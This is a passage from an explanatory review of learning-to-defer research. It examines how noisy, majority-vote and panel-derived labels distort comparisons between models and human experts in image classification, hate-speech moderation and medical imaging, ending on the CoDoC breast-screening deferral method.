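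The differences that the papers report between methods are also small. As with the clinic's panel, wrong labels can shift the measured difference between two methods by up to twice their share, even with ten classes. In the 2026 comparison, the best and worst deferral methods are 1.3 points apart, or 26 of the 2,000 test images. In the worst case, 13 wrong labels (0.65%) could produce that difference, and about 0.5% could produce the 2020 system's one-point advantage over the human alone. The best 2026 system's 7.3-point lead over the model without deferral is much safer, since only wrong labels on more than 3.6% of the images could account for it.

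The worst case is unlikely because it requires every wrong label to fall where two methods disagree and to favour the same method. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* is reassuring because it reports that removing or correcting the wrong labels left the relative rankings of models unchanged. But those rankings only compare models with each other, so the result may not hold for a deferral rule, which compares a model with a person.

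More trouble is likely in that comparison because wrong labels probably cluster among the difficult pictures, which are also the ones that a rule defers. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* found that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still get wrong have higher label uncertainty. Suppose 1% of the original labels are wrong and all of these images are in the deferred half of the 2020 experiment. They would then be about 2% of the deferred images. The human appears to err on nearly 7% of the deferred images, so up to 30% of those apparent errors could be correct answers.

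The other reason is that the model was trained on 50,000 labels from the same collection, so it may reproduce the original annotators' habits, such as labeling a certain kind of van a truck, which a crowd worker would not know about. A researcher could test for both problems with little work by removing the images whose original label most crowd workers reject and checking whether the methods still rank in the same order.

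How much the human adds also depends on the researcher's choice of model. In their other CIFAR-10 experiments, Mozannar and Sontag deliberately used a smaller network without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which reached 90.47% accuracy. They note that the full version can reach 96.2%, above the average crowd worker's 95.22%. With the full version, the case for deferring half the images would rest on far fewer pictures, and label errors would matter more.

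### Why the result does not carry over to delayed outcomes

The correct label for a photograph already exists when an annotator looks at it, and what it describes is usually visible. Annotators' mistakes come largely from blur or inattention, so asking more people tends to bring the majority closer to the correct label. A loan officer reading an application is predicting something that has not happened yet, and a radiologist may be looking for a tumour that does not show on the scan. Asking more loan officers or radiologists would not help where they all make the same mistake.

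CIFAR-10H cannot help estimate how often that happens. Both rounds of annotators looked at the same pixels, and neither had special training or a case history that might lead them to a shared conclusion. The data also lack the selection problem that affects many outcomes, since every photograph has a label regardless of earlier decisions about it. A high score on CIFAR-10H is therefore evidence that a method can learn where people and models differ in reliability when the label is nearly always right. It does not show how the method would behave with labels that contained the same mistakes the expert makes.

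## Hate-speech tweets: annotators scored against their own majority

Whether a tweet is hateful or merely rude depends partly on who reads it. Deferral researchers have often used one collection of tweets in which crowd workers made this judgement. In the usual set-up, the workers whose accuracy is being measured also helped choose the answers that count as correct.

### The tweets and their labels

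Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from language that is only offensive. They started with a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech and collected 85.4 million tweets from 33,458 accounts that had used them. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing at least one of the terms. CrowdFlower crowdworkers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The instructions defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members, and cautioned that an offensive word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful.

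Three or more workers judged each tweet, and the majority's choice became the label. Tweets with no majority received no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, reports that 92% of the tweets had exactly three workers and the rest had four to nine. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, extra workers judged a tweet when the existing judgements seemed unreliable.

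The last column below is the chance that one randomly drawn vote matches the label. It can be calculated from the other two columns if every tweet had three votes.

| Label | Majority chose it | All workers chose it | A drawn vote matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | about 75% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | about 90% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | about 90% |

Davidson and colleagues also report the platform's agreement score of 92%, which cannot be the rate at which two workers agree. Workers were unanimous on only about two-thirds of the tweets, so two workers judging the same tweet would agree about 78% of the time.

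### What a vote in the label is worth

In their 2023 benchmark, Mozannar and colleagues score one randomly drawn vote against this majority. Suppose there are two classes and three annotators, each right with probability p, independently of the others. The drawn annotator differs from the majority only when the other two outvote them. This happens when the annotator is right and the others are both wrong, with probability p(1 − p)², or when the annotator is wrong and the others are both right, with probability (1 − p)p². The two add up to p(1 − p), so the annotator's measured accuracy is

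$$A_{\text{own majority}}=1-p(1-p)$$

Annotators who guess at random score 75% against their own majority, and annotators who are right 70% of the time score 79%. Measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy, p, by (1 − p)², so it is too high for anyone who is not perfect.

Scoring an annotator against one other annotator has the opposite effect. With equal accuracies and independent errors, the agreement identity reduces to

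$$A_{\text{one other}}=1-2p(1-p)$$

At p = 0.7 this is 58%, and it is too low for any imperfect annotator who does better than chance. The same annotators can therefore look better or worse than they are, depending on how the builder makes the label.

| True accuracy | Against own majority of three | Against a majority of three others | Against one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
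| 70% | 79% | 61% | 58% |
| 80% | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% | 82% |

More votes per case weaken the effect of self-inclusion. With five annotators, those who flip a coin match the majority 69% of the time, and those who are right 70% of the time match it 75% of the time. The effect persists with three classes, partly because of the rule for ties. Workers who picked one of the three classes at random would be right a third of the time. But the rule drops every tweet on which all three workers differ, and on the remaining tweets a randomly chosen vote would match the label five times in seven, or 71%.

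A vote drawn from the real workers matches the majority of the tweet's votes, itself included, about 89% of the time, but matches another worker's vote only about 78% of the time. A new worker's agreement with the existing majorities would probably fall between those two figures.

### How the extra score affects deferral

The majority label includes the annotator's own vote but not the model's prediction, which raises only the human's score. Suppose annotators are right on 80% of a group of tweets and the model's errors are independent of theirs. The majority label is then right on 89.6% of the tweets, and an annotator agrees with it on 84%. The model needs a true accuracy of about 93% to match that 84% score.

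If annotators are right less than about 71% of the time, even a model that never errs scores lower than they do against the majority label. At 70%, the majority is right on 78.4% of tweets, so the perfect model scores 78.4% and the annotators score 79%. A deferral rule trained on these labels would send every tweet in the group to annotators who are wrong 30% of the time, even though the model is always right. A real model would also learn some of the majority's consistent mistakes, which would raise its score and offset part of the annotators' advantage.

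The effect is largest on contested tweets. A label needs at least two of the three votes, so a vote drawn at random from the three matches it with a probability of at least two-thirds on every tweet. The ideal rule therefore defers whenever the model's highest class probability is below two-thirds, regardless of what the annotators know. Suppose that on some borderline tweets each worker is equally likely to choose "hate speech" or "offensive", effectively at random. The model can match the label half the time and the drawn vote matches it 75% of the time, so the rule defers. Once the system is in use, however, the moderator who receives such a tweet has no vote in the label. The moderator would match the majority of three other people only half the time, so the 25-point advantage over the model would disappear.

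The tweets labelled hate speech resemble this example. Only about a quarter of them were unanimous, the same share that three coin tosses would produce. The workers were not necessarily guessing, because hate speech is rare in the sample and some of its labels probably come from the much larger number of offensive tweets. If each worker has a 20% chance of calling a tweet hateful, at least two out of three will do so about 10% of the time. Under either explanation, a new reader would reject many of these labels. Davidson and colleagues' classifier recovered 61% of the hate-speech labels, compared with about 75% for one worker's vote drawn at random. It is unknown how much of that 14-point difference would remain for a moderator who had not voted.

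In the 2023 benchmark, the most accurate method on these tweets was selective prediction, which defers when the model is unsure and ignores how reliable the human is. It reached 92.6%, compared with 92.4% for Mozannar and colleagues' own method, a difference of about ten tweets in a test set of roughly 5,000. A likely reason is that drawn votes differ from the label mainly on contested tweets, where the model also tends to be unsure, so modeling the human separately adds little. The test set, like the training set, scores annotators' votes against their own majority, so all of these results include the annotators' advantage on the tweets deferred to them.

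Removing the drawn vote before taking the majority would fix the problem in principle, but three votes per tweet are too few. Suppose the votes split two to one. If the drawn vote is one of the two in the majority, the remaining votes tie and the tweet loses its label. If it is the dissenting vote, the remaining two agree, so the dissenter is always scored as wrong.

The released data also give only the number of votes for each class, so a researcher cannot follow one worker from tweet to tweet. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) collected new crowd labels for an offensive-language dataset and recorded which worker gave each answer. With such records, a researcher can estimate each worker's accuracy and score their answers against other people's.

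### A fair expert and an unfair system

Mozannar and Sontag had used Davidson and colleagues' tweets in 2020, but with a simulated expert instead of the workers' votes, so self-inclusion plays no part in their experiment. To see what happens when an expert is less reliable on one dialect than another, they used a language model to predict whether each tweet was in African-American English (AAE). Their "fair" expert gave the majority label with probability 0.9 on both dialects and otherwise chose a class at random. Two biased experts had a probability of 0.75 on one dialect and 0.9 on the other.

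The deferral methods had similar accuracy. With the expert who was weaker on AAE tweets, Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 92.9%, and the confidence method from their CIFAR-10H experiment reached 92.4%. A comparison system given the expert's error rates and each tweet's dialect reached 93.2%.

Mozannar and Sontag also measured the gap between the two dialects in how often each system flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the fair expert, but combining them with the confidence method produced a gap of 0.449, about double the classifier's. An expert who erred more often on non-AAE tweets had a gap of 0.084, and the combined system's gap was 0.151, smaller than the classifier's.

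A combined system can have a larger gap between dialects than either the classifier or the expert alone, because the rule determines which of the classifier's mistakes the expert can correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 harmless tweets in each dialect and the classifier wrongly flags 47 of the AAE tweets and 25 of the others. Its confidence is low on the 25, so the rule sends them to the expert, who clears 23. Its confidence is high on the 47, perhaps because they contain words that usually mark abuse, so they stay flagged. The gap in wrongly flagged tweets rises from 22 percentage points to 45, although the expert treats both dialects alike.

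All of these figures use the majority labels to determine which tweets are harmless. If the workers mistook ordinary AAE for abuse, flagging such a tweet counts as a correct decision. Suppose 100 AAE tweets are actually harmless, but the majority labeled 30 of them offensive. An expert who matches the majority label 90% of the time flags 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. The measured false-positive rate is 10% (7 of 70), because only the 70 count as harmless, but the true rate is 34% (34 of 100). The experiment's "fair" expert is fair in that it matches the labels equally well in both dialects, so it would also reproduce any bias in them.

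There are good reasons to suspect such a bias. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2017 that many of the tweets their classifier wrongly marked as hate speech used terms common in everyday conversation among some African Americans. They thought workers had probably skimmed some tweets for hateful-looking words, since one tweet they had labelled as hate speech was a complaint about a sports team's racist name. Davidson and colleagues also found a few hateful tweets that the classifier had caught and the workers had missed.

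Davidson and colleagues now direct users of their dataset to a later paper about racial bias in this and other datasets. According to The College Fix, the researchers found that tweets believed to be by black authors were tagged as abusive much more often than those believed to be by white authors, sometimes more than twice as often. The researchers blamed oversampling of black authors' tweets and inadequate training for the people who label them. The difference in tagging rates is what one would expect if the workers' reading of the dialect were part of the problem, but it does not by itself prove that the labels are wrong, because the two sets of tweets may differ in content.

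### When the same people supply the labels and receive the cases

A company that moderates its own platform may have only the labels its moderators provide. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, call this a closed pipeline because the same people label the training cases and later receive the deferred ones.

An ordinary training step gives more weight to experts whose answer matches the true label and less to the others. Without a true label, the obvious substitute is the pipeline's own combined answer, but this scores each expert consulted against a label that includes their own answer (self-inclusion). If the pipeline consults only one person about a post, that person's answer becomes the label and so always counts as correct.

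Keswani and colleagues work through a case with two groups of posts. A share α of the experts, more than half, is biased against group 0, and the rest are biased against group 1. Each expert is always right on one group and guesses on the other. If the pipeline starts by picking experts at random, its accuracy is

$$\alpha+0.5(1-\alpha)\ \text{on group 1},\qquad (1-\alpha)+0.5\alpha\ \text{on group 0}$$

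The difference is α − 0.5. When three-quarters of the experts are biased against group 0, the pipeline starts at 87.5% on group 1 and 62.5% on group 0. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on the pipeline's own answers does not reduce this gap. Taking a majority of five randomly chosen experts would raise the two figures to about 98% and 72%, leaving the gap about as wide.

Guessing is a mild form of bias because moderators' guesses cancel out in a large enough committee. But if most moderators read a harmless phrase in African American English (AAE) as a threat, adding moderators makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

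As a remedy, Keswani and colleagues propose giving the rule some advance information about who is likely to be reliable on which posts. A platform might begin by sending posts to moderators who write in the same dialect, or check each moderator against a small set of posts with trusted labels. Training then uses the pipeline's own answers, which are better from the start. They show that the method can find a reliable expert whom the initial settings overlooked, provided that reliable experts together hold more than half of the initial weight for that kind of post. In an artificial task with two experts, each good at a different kind of case, one run with fairly weak advance information reached 92% accuracy, compared with 60% without any.

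They also tested the method on 25,000 tweets with 40 simulated moderators, 30 of whom were less accurate on posts in African-American English (AAE). A randomly chosen committee of five was right on 66% of AAE posts and 87% of other posts. Identifying two suitable moderators for each dialect in advance raised these figures to 72% and 88%.

The paper reports higher accuracy for AAE posts, even though most of the simulated moderators were weak on that dialect. The moderators' stated accuracies imply about 66% on AAE posts and 88% on the others, nearly the reverse of the reported figures, so the two group names were probably swapped. Accuracy improved for the worse-served group whichever name is right.

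*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also learns from several noisy labels per case without a clean reference, and lets the builder set a target for the model's share of the decisions. No algorithm can distinguish a majority's prejudice from a majority's correct answer using votes alone. Keswani and colleagues' method avoids this problem only to the extent that the information it is given in advance is correct.

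### Whether there is an outcome to wait for

A biopsy can show that a panel of radiologists was wrong, but it is less clear what could show that a panel of readers was wrong about a tweet. A platform could look for later evidence by recording which removals its staff reversed on appeal, having trained reviewers re-examine a sample, or checking for signs of harm, such as the targets of a post leaving the platform.

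The definition Davidson and colleagues used gives this approach some support. Whether an author meant to insult a group is a fact about the author, which a hurried reader can get wrong. An appeal by the person who complained about the team's name would have exposed that mistake.

But each kind of later evidence has gaps. Only people whose posts were removed can appeal, so appeals provide little evidence about hateful posts that stayed up. Some groups may also appeal less readily than others. Trained reviewers may know more and read more carefully, but their verdict is still an agreement label. Harm is closer to an outcome in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to trace to a single tweet. Two people who agree on what a tweet's author meant and what effect the tweet had may still disagree about whether it was bad enough to count as hate speech.

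On another view, the judgement of a suitable group of people is itself the target. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that disagreement about hate speech may reflect real differences of opinion between groups, and that the important question is whether a statement offends the group it is about. That group may be a small part of the annotator pool. If it is a fifth of the pool, its members will be the majority on only about one in ten randomly drawn panels of three.

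Fleisig and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts each annotator's rating, identifies the group a text targets, and estimates how members of that group would rate it. The model beat their baseline by 22% at predicting individual ratings and by 33% at predicting how much annotators would disagree. They also found that questions about annotators' experiences online could replace much of the demographic information needed for the predictions.

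This changes which annotators a deferral rule treats as reliable. Suppose two annotators see nothing wrong with a post, while a third, who belongs to the group it mocks, calls it hateful. The third annotator is scored as wrong against the majority label, and after enough such cases the rule learns not to send similar posts to people like them. If the target is the mocked group's judgement, the same records may show that the rule should defer to this annotator.

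A later dataset, HateXplain, suggests that much of the disagreement is about where offensive speech becomes hate speech. Its posts are classed as hate, offensive or normal, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of all annotator disagreement was between "hate" and "offensive". That is moderately more than the third expected if disagreement were spread evenly over the three pairs of classes. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones.

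Models in the same study were 22 points less accurate on posts where annotators had disagreed, under each of three training methods. The study concludes that these methods cannot recover the information that a majority vote discards. Some of this gap would exist anyway, because a label that depends on a single vote is hard to predict. But a deferral rule tends to send these posts to a human, so the choice of reference group matters most for the cases people will handle.

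Disagreement can be even more common than in Davidson and colleagues' data. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), annotators judged whether tweets were offensive, and all of them agreed on only about 43% of the tweets. Most of those were judged inoffensive, and only 8% of all the tweets were unanimously judged offensive.

If a group's judgement is the target, a builder can measure agreement without taking a majority. *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), which deals with medical judgements that lack an objective answer, divides the model's average agreement with the annotators by the annotators' average agreement with one another. A ratio above 1 means the model agrees with the annotators more than they agree with one another. The ratio avoids self-inclusion because it never scores annotators against their own votes. It could also be used to check an automated rater of tweets, but a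 high value would only mean the rater fits the people in the pool. A rater that had learned their shared misreading of a dialect would score well too, so a builder who treats the group's judgement as the target has to decide whose judgement counts before measuring anyone's accuracy.

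## Chest X-rays, eye scans and knee images: doctors scored against other doctors

Outcome labels should suit medical images better than tweets, since a patient either has fluid around the lungs or does not, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is hateful. Most imaging datasets still take their reference labels from other doctors, because more conclusive tests such as CT scans and biopsies are expensive and many patients never have one.

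### Deferral with real radiologists

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without help from an AI model. The researchers kept the model fixed and trained only the deferral rule. Besides the usual choices of leaving a case to the model or sending it to a radiologist alone, the rule could send it to a radiologist together with the model's output, which they call guidance. The rule decided separately for each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, so the model could judge some findings on an X-ray while a radiologist judged others.

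None of the radiologists in the experiment read every X-ray, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one artificial reader, separately for readings with and without guidance. They then repeated the experiment on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which contain real human readings but none made with AI help.

| Dataset | AI alone | Human alone | Human with guidance | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with guidance |
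|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the rule with guidance deferred 38.2% of decisions and beat every individual reader by at least five points. The lower two rows are weaker evidence, because Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI model and the guided human by flipping the reference label at random, with a different probability for each finding. A reader simulated this way shares most of the label's errors by construction.

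Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 benchmark used real radiologists' readings of about 4,000 chest X-rays. It predates the work that Sun and colleagues describe as the first test of deferral on real medical images with human readings. The best methods in the benchmark reached 97.8% for collapsed lung and 91.3% for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung). For the other two findings, no method did better than the human alone.

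### What the 97.5% measures

The reference labels in Collab-CXR are a panel's judgement. In *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) explain that most chest conditions have no definitive diagnosis to compare against. They asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 X-rays and give a probability for each finding. Each label is the average of the five probabilities. The radiologists did not discuss their differences, so the label is closer to a vote than to an adjudicated label.

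The dataset also includes a second standard, which scores each of the experiment's 227 radiologists against the average of the others. This keeps a radiologist's own answers out of the average they are scored against. It would not do the same for Sun and colleagues' pooled reader, which combines answers from many of the radiologists who make up that average. Sun and colleagues do not specify which standard they used. The pooled reader's score of 91.9% suggests they used the Mount Sinai panel, because the overlap should bring its score against the second standard closer to 100%.

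The 97.5% is therefore most likely the rate at which the system agrees with the average opinion of five radiologists, counting each finding on each X-ray separately. If errors were independent, a system with 97.5% accuracy per finding would get all 14 findings right on about 70% of X-rays, compared with 31% for a system with 92% accuracy. This count also gives full credit for reporting that a rare finding is absent. A reader who never reports a finding that appears on 5% of X-rays is right about it 95% of the time.

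More surprisingly, a version of the deferral rule that received only the name of the finding, without the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. Adding general image features to the same kind of rule lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. A rule based only on the name must make the same choice for every patient on a given finding, such as always leaving fractures to the model. The result is therefore some evidence of which reader is better at which finding, but it doesn't show whether a rule can recognise which patients need a doctor.

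It is also hard to reconcile with the score for ordinary deferral. Sun and colleagues report that the model beats the unguided human on several findings, including fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. The two have almost equal overall averages, so the human must be better on other findings. Choosing the better of the two for each finding should then beat both, yet ordinary deferral scored 92.0%, the same as the model alone. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting on a fairly small dataset, but a rule with 14 choices has little room to overfit. The 5.5-point benefit of offering guidance is best treated as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

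Two other details affect how the result would carry over to a hospital. First, a deferred case would go to one radiologist, whereas the pooled reader averages out individual slips. Second, the model was probably CheXpert, an image model trained on labels extracted from radiologists' reports, so it may have picked up habits that the Mount Sinai panel shares. Sun and colleagues call it CheXbert, which is a program that labels written reports, but Moehring and colleagues name CheXpert, as does *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of the same 324 cases.

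### Labels taken from written reports

Extracting labels from reports is the cheapest way to label medical images. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, and CheXpert both get their labels from a program that looks for the same 14 findings in each report. According to *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, two radiologists labelled 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, and two reviewed 1,000 CheXpert reports and settled their disagreements by consensus. Because these checkers were also working from the reports, they could catch the program misreading the phrase "no pneumothorax", but not a pneumothorax that the radiologist who wrote the report had overlooked.

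Such labels leave no obvious way to score the human, because a radiologist whose own reading is used as y is always right. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a deferral rule on MIMIC-CXR and scored the whole system as if every deferred patient received the correct diagnosis. When looking for fluid around the lungs, their method deferred 36% of patients, while an earlier method deferred 69% for the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). The lower rate saves doctors a useful amount of time, but the experiment provides no evidence about which patients a real radiologist would diagnose better than the model, because deferring another patient to a perfect human can never make the overall score worse.

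### Majority vote and discussion on the same scans

Eye screening shows most clearly how much a better panel changes the results. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and doctors grade the damage from a photograph of the back of the eye on a five-step scale from none to proliferative (the growth of new, fragile vessels). Patients with moderate damage or worse need to see a specialist. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discuss every disagreement until they agreed. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs separately.

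The table scores each reader against the specialists' final agreed grade and treats moderate or worse damage as disease.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

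Taking a majority vote corrects much of what a single specialist misses, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 eyes graded moderate or worse after discussion. It also put ten eyes in that group that were graded lower after discussion. Majority vote and discussion therefore gave different labels to 35 of the 1,813 photographs (1.9%) at this threshold. The specialists had helped set the grades they were scored against, which may explain part of their lead over the ophthalmologists.

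A retinal specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the agreed grade. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of damage. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as a speck of dust on the lens that looked like a lesion. Discussion works well for correcting these mistakes. A reader who has overlooked a small red dot can usually see it once a colleague points to it, and readers can recognize a speck of dust because it appears in photograph after photograph.

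In discussion, the specialists also found that the written definitions did not settle some borderline cases, so they agreed on more precise definitions. They later said their grading had been more exact than normal clinical practice. Some disagreements with the adjudicated label therefore reflect a convention the other doctors did not know. A deferral rule trained on such labels would count these disagreements as the doctors' errors.

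The choice of label also changed how much better one model looked than another. Krause and colleagues measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, 299 × 299 pixels | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model, 779 × 779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
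| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Both weaker models scored better against the majority vote than against the adjudicated grade, while the best model scored the same on each. The effect was stronger for detecting mild damage, which often shows only as microaneurysms. On that task, higher resolution raised the AUC only slightly against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grade. This is probably because a microaneurysm fills at most about one pixel in the smaller image and nearly seven in the larger one. The low-resolution model could hardly detect microaneurysms, and scoring it against a majority vote that misses them does not penalise it for missing them too. The pneumonia examples involved the same kind of shared error, and here discussion among specialists was enough to expose it.

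There were more than 1.6 million training images, and adjudicating them all would have been very expensive. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 images and used them only to choose settings such as image resolution.

### Dividing retinal scans between model and doctors

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used retinal photographs to show that a model that beats doctors on average should still not handle every case. It used one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the model's errors, a version of the method that Mozannar and colleagues later recommended trying first.

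The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5%, measured against adjudicated grades. Giving every photograph to the model reduced the error rate to 4%, and dividing the photographs between the model and the doctors reduced it to roughly 3.5%. The doctors were less likely than the model to make an error on about 5% of the photographs. The method could also pick out a group containing 44% of the photographs, and the model made no errors on that group by the same grades.

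Some of the improvement comes from how Raghu and colleagues allocated the doctors' readings. They kept the total number of readings fixed, so each photograph the model handled left an extra reading for another photograph. If the model handles 500 of 1,000 photographs, each of the other 500 can have two doctors instead of one. The 3.5% therefore includes the benefit of a second opinion as well as that of sending photographs to the right reader, and a clinic that deferred each case to a single doctor should expect a smaller gain.

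Raghu and colleagues trained the two error-predicting networks on agreement rather than on adjudicated grades. For the doctors' errors, they labelled a photograph 0 if its graders agreed with one another and 1 if they did not. For the model's errors, they checked whether the model agreed with the graders. A photograph on which every doctor missed the same lesion was therefore labelled 0, as if the doctors had made no error. The deferral rule still did better than both the doctors and the model when tested against the adjudicated grades, which is evidence that disagreement between doctors helps predict where they err.

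The margin over full automation was only half a percentage point, though. In Krause and colleagues' photographs, replacing majority vote with discussion changed 1.9% of the labels at the same threshold. By the worst-case reasoning used for CIFAR-10H, wrong test labels on 0.25% of the photographs could account for the whole margin. That is unlikely, but the benefit of dividing cases between the model and doctors is much less certain than the model's advantage over a single doctor.

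Raghu and colleagues also tried an ideal version that sorted photographs by the readers' actual error rates, and it did far better than the trained one. They concluded that better predictions of error might help more than a better diagnostic model. But the ideal version overstates what is achievable, because it uses the sampled doctors' actual mistakes, including random slips that no network could predict.

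### When the panel is unsure

Dermatologists often cannot settle on one diagnosis from a photograph of a rash, so they write a ranked list of possibilities. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) studies what happens when a dataset turns several such lists into a single correct answer. The usual method gives each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then adds up the weights for each diagnosis. Suppose two dermatologists put eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third reverses them. Eczema gets 2.5 and psoriasis 2, or 56% and 44% of the total. The label becomes "eczema", and a model that answers "psoriasis" is marked wrong.

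Stutz and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for such a close result. The dataset may have too few opinions, or unreliable ones, which more or better readers could fix. Or the photograph may not contain enough information to tell the conditions apart, in which case even a hundred dermatologists might disagree. Their alternative to the usual method uses a statistical model to estimate how plausible each diagnosis is, given the lists and an assumption about how reliable the dermatologists are. It then scores a classifier against the whole range of plausible answers. On their skin images, a large part of the dataset had considerable uncertainty about the correct diagnosis, and the usual method substantially overestimated the classifiers' performance.

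For a deferral rule, this would mean giving the model and the doctor partial credit on cases that divided the panel. In the example, "eczema" might score 0.56 and "psoriasis" 0.44, so a doctor who preferred psoriasis would no longer score much worse than a model that had learned to predict the panel's favourite. The rule would then be less likely to keep such cases with the model. But the plausible answers still come from the dermatologists' lists, so the method would leave out any condition that none of them wrote down, even if the patient had it.

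### What discussion cannot add

Krause and colleagues' study contains a small example of this limit. Diabetes can also cause swelling at the centre of the retina, and doctors generally need a stereoscopic image or a cross-sectional scan to diagnose it. The photographs were flat, so the specialists instead graded whether fatty deposits called hard exudates lay close to the centre. They disagreed at first about how close counted, but resolved this through discussion. That made the label consistent, but it could not show whether the retina was swollen. Krause and colleagues recommend adding cross-sectional scans for this reason.

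A sign that is visible in the image but that nobody has learned to read is a harder case than the swelling, which doctors know they are missing. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) found evidence of such signs in X-rays of arthritic knees. Radiologists grade these X-rays on a standard severity scale, using features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress.

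Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on the same kind of X-ray to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grades. When they compared patients with equally severe knees, the racial gap in pain shrank by 9% when severity was measured by the radiologists' grades and by 43% when it was measured by the network's predictions. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. Much of the additional pain therefore seems to come from something in the knee that shows on the X-ray but isn't reflected in the standard grade.

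The difference matters for treatment because surgeons consider both the X-ray and the pain when deciding who should have a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery from about 11% to about 22%. They did not select patients for surgery this way, so it remains unknown whether the newly eligible patients would benefit as much as those who qualify now.

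Pain scores are also imperfect labels, because they come from a questionnaire and mood, medication and other illnesses can affect the answers. More than half of the racial gap in pain remained after adjusting for the network's score. A network could also narrow the gap by detecting something in the image that correlates with race but is unrelated to the cause of pain, so it matters whether its score tracks pain among patients of the same race. Pierson and colleagues found that the network's ability to narrow the gap depended on training it on a racially and socially diverse set of patients.

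Three radiologists discussing the same X-rays would probably not have found what the network found. They could correct one another's mistakes, such as an overlooked bone spur, but if they all applied the same scale, they would have no reason to raise a feature that it leaves out. If a clinic trained a deferral rule on their agreed grades, the network would be counted as wrong whenever it graded a knee as severe and the panel graded it as mild. The rule would learn to send those knees to a radiologist, who would grade them as mild again.

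## Breast screening: deferral trained on cancers found within 39 months

Breast screening programmes can compare readers' decisions with later outcomes, because women return every few years and the programmes trace cancers diagnosed between screens. In the UK, women attend every three years and two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and if they disagree, a third opinion, called arbitration, may settle it. The programme then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests, which may include a biopsy.

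Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, used such records to train a deferral rule on outcome labels. They call the rule CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

### The advantage function

CoDoC's training records contain the AI's score for each mammogram, the clinicians' decision, and whether a biopsy confirmed cancer, but not the image itself. CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged because hospitals often aren't allowed to modify a commercial model. CoDoC only has to learn at which scores the clinicians do better than the AI.

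CoDoC maximises a weighted sum, λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity, where the builder picks λ between 0 and 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor target because only 1.6% of the women in the UK test set had cancer, so a system that cleared everyone would be more accurate than double reading.

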